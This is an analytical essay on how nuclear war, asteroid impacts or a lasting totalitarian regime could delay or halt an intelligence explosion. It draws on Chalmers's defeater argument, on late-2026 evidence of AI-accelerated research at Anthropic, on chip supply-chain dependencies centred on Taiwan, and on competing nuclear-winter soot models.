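# Nuclear war, asteroid impacts and lasting totalitarianism as obstacles to an intelligence explosion

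## The argument for an intelligence explosion and its proviso

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence, in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems design better AI systems, which in turn design still better ones. Writers have argued since the 1960s that this would produce superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. The argument usually carries the proviso that nothing stops technological progress first. A nuclear war or a large asteroid impact could stop it. A worldwide totalitarian regime that lasted for centuries might also do so, without destroying anything.

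### From Good to Chalmers

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked as a statistician on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, published the argument in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often drop this condition. The passage has no condition about wars or disasters. Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent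 machine early, so he would have counted a long interruption as a danger in itself.

A machine that could design its successor might still never do so. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument with that gap in view ("singularity" is his word for the intelligence explosion). He uses "AI" in a narrow sense, for a system at least as intelligent as an average human. Others call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though their definitions vary. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

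1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Absent defeaters, if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these limits to be cautious. In 2010 he would have been surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. The limits also make the conclusion a substantive claim. The economist Robin Hanson objected that rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered that scores rising by three points a decade would add only 90 points in three centuries, far less than the difference between a mouse and a human.

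Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation to argue for the step to AI. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will in time be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour, and that such a simulation would count as AI. He also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, human engineers should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom replied that intelligence may have evolved only by extraordinary luck, and that our existence doesn't show otherwise, since any beings who ask the question must live where intelligence did evolve. Chalmers accepted enough of this to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

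Getting from AI to AI+ requires a method of creating intelligence that its users can easily improve. Human reproduction is not such a method, and neither is brain emulation, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain itself. Machine learning is a better candidate, because engineers who have built a human-level system with a learning algorithm can then improve the algorithm and extend the training.

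Most of the difficulty lies in the last step, to AI++. Chalmers needs a proportionality thesis, on which an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence and each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, 49 generations are enough. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never passes about 21%, and there is no explosion. The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this objection, and Chalmers replied that his argument stipulates a minimum gain for every generation. The stipulation makes the argument valid but leaves open whether real systems would keep achieving that minimum, and Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument that they would.

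### What counts as a defeater

All three premises are about capacities, which people or machines may fail to use. Chalmers assumes that anyone able to do something will do it if they are motivated enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. A defeater is whatever keeps intelligent systems "from manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems". Chalmers names disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A disaster removes the favourable circumstances, as in his example of a nuclear war that sets technology back enormously. Disinclination means that people, or the machines that succeed them, prefer not to build anything more intelligent. Active prevention means that somebody uses legal, financial or military means to stop those who want to build it. Any of these could happen before AI, between AI and AI+, or later.

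Chalmers deliberately defines defeaters narrowly. If anything that prevents an intelligence explosion counted as one, his conclusion would amount to little more than the claim that superintelligence will come unless it does not. An upper limit on possible intelligence, or the shrinking gains in the example above, would therefore not be a defeater, because it would mean that the capacity was missing and a premise was false. A nuclear war is a defeater because it could prevent an intelligence explosion even if every premise were true.

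The proviso makes the argument hard to refute but, on its own, of little use for prediction. When the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that people may destroy themselves with weapons, disease or environmental damage before any explosion, Chalmers answered "Perhaps so, perhaps not" and said that the limited conclusion was enough for him. Anyone forecasting the date of an explosion also has to estimate the probability of defeaters, and Chalmers gives no estimate.

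Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, which include both disinclination and active prevention. He hardly argues for this ranking, and some of what he reports counts against it. When he discussed the matter with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States government would not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Chalmers also doubts that prevention could succeed indefinitely. Rivalry between states is a good reason for that doubt, but it would not apply under a single world government.

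Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon discussed these obstacles in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), a survey written from the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In considering when AI might arrive, they listed four "speed bumps" that could slow its arrival. The first two were that computer hardware might stop improving at its old pace and that researchers might use up the easy discoveries. The third was societal collapse, which they thought a political, economic, technological or natural disaster could cause, and during which AI progress would more or less stall. The fourth was disinclination, in which they included active prevention. They gave stable global totalitarianism as a political arrangement that might let people delay or prevent the science that leads to AI, citing the economist Bryan Caplan, who had argued that such a regime could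 last.

Most people would group totalitarianism with the catastrophes, but it makes sense to treat it separately because it would stop AI development in a different way. After a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, survivors might want computers but lack the factories and electricity to make them. Under a worldwide totalitarian regime, the factories and engineers could still be there, and AI work would stop because the rulers had forbidden it. An interruption caused by destruction lasts until people rebuild, and how long that takes depends on what survived. A ban lasts until the rulers fall or change their minds, which could happen within a day or take a thousand years. Rulers can also decide to build AI themselves, so the probability that such a regime arises is not the same as the probability that AI development stops.

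### How large an interruption has to be

Some of these events would delay an intelligence explosion only briefly, as the term "speed bump" suggests, but others would prevent it, so it helps to distinguish three sizes of interruption.

- A **delay** lasts years. A regional war destroys several of the factories that make advanced computer chips, and companies spend six years replacing them.
- A **setback** lasts from decades to millennia. A nuclear war and the famine after it ruin the industrial economies, and the survivors' descendants need a century and a half to make advanced chips again.
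- A **permanent stop** lasts for ever. An asteroid large enough to kill every human being would cause one.

The same kind of disaster can interrupt AI development for very different lengths of time. A nuclear exchange confined to two countries might delay it by a few years, while one between the largest arsenals could delay it by generations. How much a delay matters also depends on the claim in question. Six years would make little difference to Chalmers's "within centuries", but would invalidate a forecast that names a particular year. A setback of two thousand years would exceed Chalmers's time limits, but Good's reasoning would still apply to whoever came afterwards.

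Published probabilities of human extinction are not enough to determine how likely such interruptions are, because halting AI work takes far less damage than killing everyone. To cause extinction, a disaster has to reach every surviving community, including those on remote islands and those that already live without modern industry. A war that spared nine people in ten could still halt AI development by destroying something the work cannot do without.

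A catastrophe can be much more likely to halt AI development than to cause extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that a certain catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening in the coming century, and that if it happened, it would have a 1% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of halting AI development for at least a decade. The probability of extinction is then 10% × 1%, or 0.1%, while the probability of a halt is 10% × 50%, or 5%, fifty times as large. An extinction estimate for war or asteroids is therefore only a lower bound on the probability of a halt, which is what an AI forecaster needs. Estimates that combine all causes of extinction may not even be a lower bound, because some include extinction by AI, and a superintelligence would have to exist before it could kill everyone.

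### AI development in late 2026

An interruption can prevent an intelligence explosion only if it comes in time, and AI systems already do much of the work of improving AI. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. In that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document published with a new model), Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress, but it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, as Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. More recently, METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and found that scores on its capability index had risen since October 2025 at about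 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, as 80,000 Hours reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met its own doubling threshold, based on models it expects to build. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, fell short of the threshold.

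These findings cover one company, and outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details would help others go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The threshold also leaves room for judgement. It requires progress, observed or expected, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and a plausible case that AI is the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra reads METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's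 Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic may have crossed it as early as July.

People still direct this research, so it is not yet the process that Good described. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that AI models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention but could soon be able to. In the same post, which Reuters covered in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, he announced two delays, a mild case of what Chalmers called disinclination. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and it has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Even 90 days would be a small fraction of the shortest interruption defined above.

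## What AI development depends on and how long each part takes to replace

AI development can stop for years only if companies lose something that takes years to replace. The most likely such loss is the supply of AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models, because only a handful of firms in a few countries make them. Companies also need data centres, electricity, skilled staff and investors.

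### From chip design to capital

Four American companies (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) design most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that in 2025 these companies took over 90% by value of the world's supply of two essential components, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. A finished design is a set of files, which engineers can copy in minutes. But they write each design for one manufacturer's process. Moving it to another usually takes a year or more, because they have to rework the circuits and order new masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern).

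Lithography machines print the patterns on silicon wafers. Chipmakers name each generation of their process by a length in nanometres, and newer generations have smaller numbers. The OECD notes that a plant needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to make chips at 5 nanometres or below, which include leading AI chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines. It shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with EUV only around 2019. A second supplier would already know that the method works, but it would probably still need most of a decade.

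The fabrication plants, or fabs, are mostly in Taiwan. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes over 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Semafor. Bloomberg Economics puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips (which compute rather than store data) at only 62%, as reported in Al-Eqtisadiah's *حرب الـ10 تريليونات دولار.. الصراع الأمريكي الصيني في تايوان*. Bloomberg's figure is probably lower because it counts more chip generations as "most advanced". A forecast in the Taipei Times (2023) predicted that Taiwan's share of chips from 7 to 3 nanometres would fall from 80% to 66% by 2026, which is close to Bloomberg's figure.

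In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Study Identifies Benefits and Vulnerabilities of Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* estimated that the rest of the world would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace Taiwan's foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies. Three years looks optimistic, because TSMC's first advanced American plant, in Arizona, took about four and a half years to go from announcement in May 2020 to volume production in late 2024. TSMC had its own engineers to help, though it wasn't under emergency pressure.

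AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor fast enough to keep it in use. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this memory. TSMC then packages the chips by mounting processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the memory shortage from 2025 and projects that it will last through 2027, even though customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines. Adding memory capacity therefore seems to take two or three years, even with plenty of money.

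Most finished chips go to the United States. It accounts for 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022, and China for about 10%, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Data centres are quicker to replace than fabs. A large one takes a year or two to build and much less time to fill with hardware. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

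Electricity supply can take longer to replace. OpenAI's data centres alone had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier and enough for about 1.5 million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A gas-fired power station takes several years to plan and build, and a nuclear one often takes more than ten. Companies can build a new data centre wherever there is spare power, but they cannot move a fab. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and in July 2026 Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, warned that disrupting the island's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economics ministry dismissed the warning, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026).

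Skilled workers' experience is hard to replace, even though labour makes up less than 2% of the cost of processing a wafer, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs* reports that 26 of TSMC's 30 core executives are Taiwanese, and the Stimson Center expects Taiwan's pool of skilled workers to keep most advanced production there for the foreseeable future. Engineers learn much of the work over several years at a running plant, so losing the plants would also make it harder to train their successors.

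Capital is the easiest input to move and perhaps also the easiest to lose. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) projected $2.3 trillion of private investment in fabs of all kinds between 2024 and 2032, compared with $720 billion in the ten years to 2022. Investors can redirect such sums within weeks, but they might hold back for years after a crash.

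### Why the loss of one part stops the rest

Every AI chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of these limits how many chips can be finished. If manufacturers have enough processors for ten million chips, memory for eight million and packaging for nine million, they can finish only eight million. If they have no memory, they can't finish any, and the processors and packaging are of no use for AI. Shortages earlier in the supply chain have the same effect, since a fab can't make processors without both lithography machines and purified chemicals.

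The Semiconductor Industry Association and the Boston Consulting Group counted more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region holds over 65% of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry study details semiconductor industry globalization problem*. Losing one of these regions would not always stop production at once, because companies keep stocks, suppliers elsewhere hold the rest of the market, and less urgent customers can wait.

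Recent shortages have followed this pattern on a small scale. From late 2024 to early 2025, packaging was the scarcest component, and the four American designers took nearly all that TSMC could supply. TSMC added capacity and the shortage eased within about a year, but by then memory had run short. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* describes the gap between packaging supply and demand narrowing from about 20% to about 10% during 2026, while delivery times for AI chips did not improve because memory was now delaying them. The general chip shortage that began in 2020 lasted until about 2023, even though nearly all the world's fabs kept running, because demand grew faster than companies could add capacity.

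None of these shortages halted AI development. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, even though memory ran short that year. Such shortages limit growth, whereas the destruction of TSMC's plants would remove most of the supply of AI chips.

### A war over Taiwan

A war between China and the United States over Taiwan could cut off much of the world's supply of AI chips without any use of nuclear weapons. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that one side would probably destroy much of the island's chip industry once fighting began. If China captured the plants intact, it would struggle to get TSMC's staff to cooperate. An invasion might stop production even without a wider war. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) expects the resulting sanctions to shut down most of the world's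 AI chip production. When the essay on war timelines appeared, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave an invasion about a 22% chance by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The essay considered the first figure a little high.

Such a war would cause a worldwide depression. Bloomberg Economics estimates a loss of $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world output, more than the COVID-19 pandemic or the 2007–2009 financial crisis cost. China's economy would shrink by 11% and America's by 6.6%. South Korea's would shrink by 23%, which matters for AI because two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are Korean. A confidential 2022 industry study estimated larger losses of 16% for China and 11% for the United States, according to Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. A blockade would cost much less.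 Vision of Humanity reports an estimate of about 2.8% of world output in the first year. Even in the worst of these cases, most countries would still have their farms, power grids and universities, so companies could start rebuilding at once.

Plants elsewhere could fill only part of the gap by 2027. TrendForce reports that TSMC's Arizona site already makes 4-nanometre chips and may make 3-nanometre chips in 2027, but that customers have booked all its capacity. Samsung and Intel also have advanced plants. The Semiconductor Industry Association expected in a 2024 report that leading-edge production would spread from Taiwan and South Korea to the United States, Europe and Japan by 2032. Growth is slow for now. According to SemiMedia, the research firm IDC forecasts that foundry capacity will grow by 8.4% a year in the United States and 2.8% a year in Taiwan between 2025 and 2029, or about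 38% and 12% over the four years.

If AI companies outbid phone makers for the output of the surviving plants, they might get a large part of their 2025 supply of processors. The four American designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor output that year, and phones and personal computers took much of the rest. AI companies would still have to adapt their designs and find somewhere to package the chips, which TSMC has mostly done in Taiwan. AI chips are also taking a growing share of advanced production, so there will be less to take from other customers each year. For the first year or two after a war, the supply of new AI chips could fall close to zero.

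Published estimates of the delay range from less than two years to fifteen. The essay on war timelines cites one report that gives other firms 20 months to catch up with TSMC. ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?* forecasts that world chip output would fall to the level of the early 2000s "for perhaps 15 years" if war or an embargo destroyed Taiwan's industry. These estimates measure different things, since a rival could match TSMC's technology in 20 months and still have far too few plants. ChinaTalk's figure covers every kind of chip and assumes that fabs, tools and know-how would all have to be rebuilt, at a cost in the trillions of dollars. That forecast is hard to reconcile with the large share of the world's fabs outside Taiwan, unless those fabs also stopped for lack of Taiwanese parts.

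The association's minimum of three years and TSMC's four and a half years in Arizona are better guides for AI chips. Production would probably take three to six years to regain its pre-war level, or longer if the fighting continued or investors feared another war. AI development would lose less time because it could continue with the chips companies already had.

### What would survive a loss of new chips

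Trained models are files, and companies can keep copies in many places. Published methods are safer still, since thousands of libraries and computers hold them, although the leading companies keep many of their best methods secret. Both are of little use without chips. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s (the Nvidia processor Epoch uses as its unit), of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with Epoch's recent trend, the total sold will reach around 50 million by the end of the year.

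*Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* estimates that 4% of these chips fail permanently each year. Part of the evidence is a study of 608 H100s, in which 8 suffered one type of permanent memory fault within 146 days, a rate of 3.3% a year. Evidence from an older machine is consistent with this estimate. The American supercomputer Summit ran over 27,000 Nvidia processors from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that its operators had to replace them all. Operators of AI data centres often retire chips before they fail because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, but they would have no such reason if newer chips were unavailable.

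Chips may fail at a higher rate under heavy use. *Could GPU hardware failures limit AI training scaling* reports that Meta had over 400 hardware failures in 54 days when it trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 processors. If each failure had destroyed a processor, Meta would have lost processors at a rate of about 17% a year. Many failures only caused interruptions, so 15% is a pessimistic assumption. If a fraction *f* of the chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share left after *t* years is (1 − *f*)^*t*.

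| Years without new chips | Share left at 4% a year | Share left at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 61% |
| 5 | 82% | 44% |
| 10 | 66% | 20% |

At 4% a year, half the chips would still work after 17 years. At 15%, half would be gone in a little over four.

Researchers could also get more out of the chips that remained. Better algorithms let a company train a model of given ability with less computation, and Longterm Wiki's *Compute & Hardware*, a compiled reference page, estimates that this efficiency doubles every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). If that rate continued for three years without new chips, efficiency would rise about 23-fold while 12% of the chips failed. The remaining chips could then do about 20 times as much as the original stock could with the old methods. If the stock had also kept tripling each year, the gain would have been about 600-fold. A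 20-fold gain takes a little under half as many doublings as a 600-fold one. If each doubling counts equally, three years without new chips would therefore bring about 1.4 years of ordinary progress, and AI would arrive about 1.6 years late. With a doubling time of 14 months, the delay would be two years.

This is probably too optimistic, because finding better algorithms takes a great deal of computation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent most of its research computing in 2024 on experiments rather than on the final training of its models. The rate of improvement was also measured over years in which companies' computing power grew severalfold. With a fixed number of chips, a researcher who wants to test a method on a larger model has to wait longer or give up other experiments. Some methods show a benefit only in large models, so progress would slow as more of the remaining ideas needed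 experiments too large for the surviving chips. It would stop if researchers reached the minimum computation a model needs to do the job.

A government could postpone that point by giving more of the existing chips to research. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of them for research and training. The United States as a whole had the equivalent of about 14 million, if its share of the computing power added since 2022 is a fair guide. A single national project with all of them would have had about sixteen times OpenAI's research capacity, which is two years of growth at the company's recent pace of fourfold a year. Taking them would mean shutting down most commercial AI services, and it would be hard to train one model on chips scattered across many sites. Even a partial transfer could make up for much of the growth lost in the first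 year or two without new chips, provided that the data centres still had electricity, cooling and staff. American data centres would probably keep all three during a conventional war in East Asia, but might lose them in a nuclear war.

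## Nuclear war: what it would destroy and how likely it is

A nuclear war between the largest powers would cut off electricity to American data centres and kill many of the people who run them. It would also destroy chip factories or ruin the countries that supply them. A smaller war elsewhere could slow AI development only by disrupting trade, investment and food supplies. Whether such a war would cause famine far from the fighting depends on how much soot burning cities would send into the stratosphere, and scientists disagree widely about that.

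### From a detonation to a famine

When a nuclear weapon explodes over a city, its heat arrives first and can start fires kilometres away. The shock wave that follows flattens buildings and starts more fires by breaking gas pipes. The fires can produce many times as much smoke as the mushroom cloud, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons (the energy of 15,000 tons of TNT) and burned about 13 square kilometres. Many modern warheads are several times as powerful.

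A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere causes an electromagnetic pulse but burns nothing on the ground. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules, the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, and they give off a burst of radio energy that can damage electronics over a whole region. A slower disturbance of the magnetic field then drives currents through long power lines and can overheat large transformers. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and street lights failed in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Engineers disagree about whether such an explosion over the United States would black out a few states for days or most of the country for months. A large transformer usually takes more than a year to replace, and manufacturers could not supply hundreds at once. Data centres have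 backup generators but typically store fuel for only a few days.

Refineries, water pumps and payment systems stop working without electricity, and trade stops with them. The National Academies' committee expected such failures to spread through supply chains, finance and communications to countries that no weapon had hit, though it did not estimate how far.

Soot would spread the damage furthest. Sunlight heats the black particles, which warm the air around them and rise with it. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere is above the rain and can stay there for years, spreading around the world and blocking sunlight. Severe cooling caused this way is called nuclear winter.

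In 2022 a team that included the climate scientists Alan Robock and Brian Toon published an estimate of the resulting famine in *Nature Food*. They put six quantities of soot into a climate model, then used the temperatures, rainfall and sunlight it predicted in models of crops and fisheries. They measured soot in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes. The five smaller quantities represent wars between India and Pakistan. The largest represents a war in which warheads hit cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

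| Soot | Warheads on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years | US food supply | China's food supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | +70.8% | −2.1% |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | −0.5% | −40.6% |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | −32.7% | −59.8% |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | −60.4% | −75.2% |
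| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | −78.9% | −81.5% |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | −99.1% | −99.6% |

The last two columns compare the calories available in the second year with those of 2010, assuming that countries stop trading food and people eat half the grain that now feeds livestock. The American supply rises in the mildest case because the country grows so much animal feed.

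Average temperatures over farmland would fall by up to 1.5 °C with 5 Tg of soot and by up to 14.8 °C with 150 Tg. For comparison, the whole Earth was about 5 °C colder during the last Ice Age. The world's main crops would yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years in the mildest case and about 90% fewer in the third and fourth years of the worst. Even the 7% drop would be the largest since international records began in 1961.

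The death tolls depend heavily on what governments do. The team assumed that countries would use up their food stocks in the first year, and that in the second year as many people as possible would get 1,911 calories a day and the rest nothing. If countries instead shared all their food equally, wasted none of it and ate all the grain now fed to animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 Tg of soot, so most of the famine deaths in the regional wars would result from how food was distributed. The team left out cold-tolerant crops, greenhouses and foods that grow with little light, all of which could save lives. It also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser and the extra ultraviolet radiation from damage to the ozone layer, which would increase the number of deaths.

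In another simulation of a war between the United States and Russia, described in the science magazine Eos, the world cools by nearly 10 °C within two or three years, sunlight at the surface falls by about 75% and rainfall falls by 58%. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) cites an estimate that 150 Tg of soot would destroy up to 75% of the world's ozone. The soot itself blocks ultraviolet light, so people and crops would be most exposed as it cleared. All these results start from an assumed quantity of soot in the upper atmosphere.

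### How much soot would reach the stratosphere

Robock and Toon's group and a group at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, both modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons over the other's cities. Hess (2020) compared their methods in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*. Both groups used the same climate model but disagreed about the fires.

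Michael Mills and colleagues concluded in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014) that a regional nuclear war could send about 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. About half would still be there after six years. Average surface temperatures would be the lowest in 1,000 years, and frosts would shorten growing seasons by up to 40 days in the second to fifth years after the war.

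*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), by Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, found no nuclear winter. They simulated the fireball and the fire, which produced 3.7 Tg of soot, not much less than Mills had assumed. But most of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain soon removed much of it. The cooling was slight, and after the first five years they could not distinguish it from normal variation. When they placed 5 Tg of soot at the height Mills had used, they got a climate much like his.

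The quantity that matters comes from a simple product:

*soot in the upper atmosphere = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of fuel that burns × share of burnt fuel that becomes soot × share of soot that escapes the rain*

A hundred Hiroshima-sized fires would burn 1,300 square kilometres, so to produce 5 Tg of soot, every square metre burned would have to yield almost 4 kilograms. If 2% of the burnt fuel became soot, each square metre would need at least 190 kilograms of fuel. Toon's group estimated between 126 and 945 kilograms per square metre for the fifty most important urban targets in the two countries. Reisner's group was reluctant to model an attack on a foreign city, so it used a suburb of Atlanta with about 10 kilograms per square metre.

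Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen mainly criticised that choice in their 2019 reply. In a firestorm, many fires merge into one column of rising air that can carry smoke very high, as happened in Hamburg and Hiroshima. By the usual criteria, a firestorm needs at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, so the Atlanta suburb had too little for one. The critics also objected that Reisner had simulated only 40 minutes of burning, when the wartime fires lasted for hours, and had assumed dry air. Water vapour condensing in a smoke plume releases heat, which lifts the smoke further.

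Reisner's group answered with new simulations. Raising the fuel to 40 kilograms only doubled the soot, and raising it to 720 kilograms increased the soot only sixfold, because the fire ran short of oxygen. The group had also assumed that all the carbon in the fuel became soot, which it thought overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100. On those figures, even the densest fuel would produce only about 0.2 to 2 Tg (3.7 × 6, divided by 100 or by 10). The group added that Indian and Pakistani cities are largely concrete, which would collapse into rubble and smoulder, and that moist air could bring more rain as well as more lift.

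Robock's point about fuel is a serious objection to the 2018 result, because the study simulated a suburb of Atlanta, which is a poor guide to central Karachi. The group's newer simulations address part of this objection, but the group conceded that they modeled a different kind of mass fire, not a firestorm. Neither group has good measurements of how much fuel a South Asian city contains or of how modern buildings burn after a blast.

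*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), by other scientists, models the same hundred explosions and partly supports both groups. According to ZME Science, it found that fires in dense city centres would cool the world by 1 to 1.5 °C, while fires in suburbs would have little or no effect. The main disagreement is therefore about the fuel, which field surveys could measure.

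Large wildfires provide some real-world evidence. Fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–2020 put smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight lifted it higher and it stayed for months, as Robock and Toon's models predict. But those fires put up at most about 0.02 Tg of soot, 1/250 of 5 Tg. They confirm that sunlight can lift soot, but they don't show how much soot a burning city would produce.

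Ross (2025) observes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that university and civilian researchers mostly predict severe cooling after a nuclear war, while researchers at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross argues that the laboratories benefit from a military strategy that allows for striking first, which would be self-defeating if smoke from the enemy's cities ruined the attacker's harvests. This incentive may explain which doubts the laboratories choose to investigate, but it doesn't show whether those doubts are correct, for example whether a large fire runs out of oxygen.

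The National Academies' committee took neither side and ran no models of its own. According to Ross's summary of its findings, existing studies largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cause substantial cooling, but disagree about whether that much soot would get there. The committee found the most uncertainty in the first step, the fires and their smoke, and in the last, the response of ecosystems and societies. Each step depends on the one before, so the uncertainty grows from step to step. The committee did not estimate deaths, and it left out radioactive fallout, which was outside its brief. It recommended that several groups run their models on the same scenarios, and it proposed four, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. A United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war should report in 2027.

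The committee also criticised earlier studies for assuming too large a war. It thought countries were more likely to use about half of their warheads than all of them. The world had about 9,615 deployable warheads in June 2025, so the war behind the 150 Tg estimate would use nearly half of them on cities alone. Countries would aim many of their warheads at missile silos, airfields and submarine bases, where there is less to burn, so 150 Tg is probably too high for today's arsenals. But if even a tenth of that soot reached the stratosphere, the effect would be close to the 16 Tg case, in which more than 900 million people go without food. Reisner's simulations of a hundred small weapons do not rule out nuclear winter after thousands of larger ones.

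### What three sizes of war would do to AI development

The damage to AI development has to be inferred from these estimates and from how long it takes to replace chips, power stations and skilled people. A few detonations would probably cause a delay, and a full exchange would probably cause a setback. A regional war could cause either, depending on how much soot it produced.

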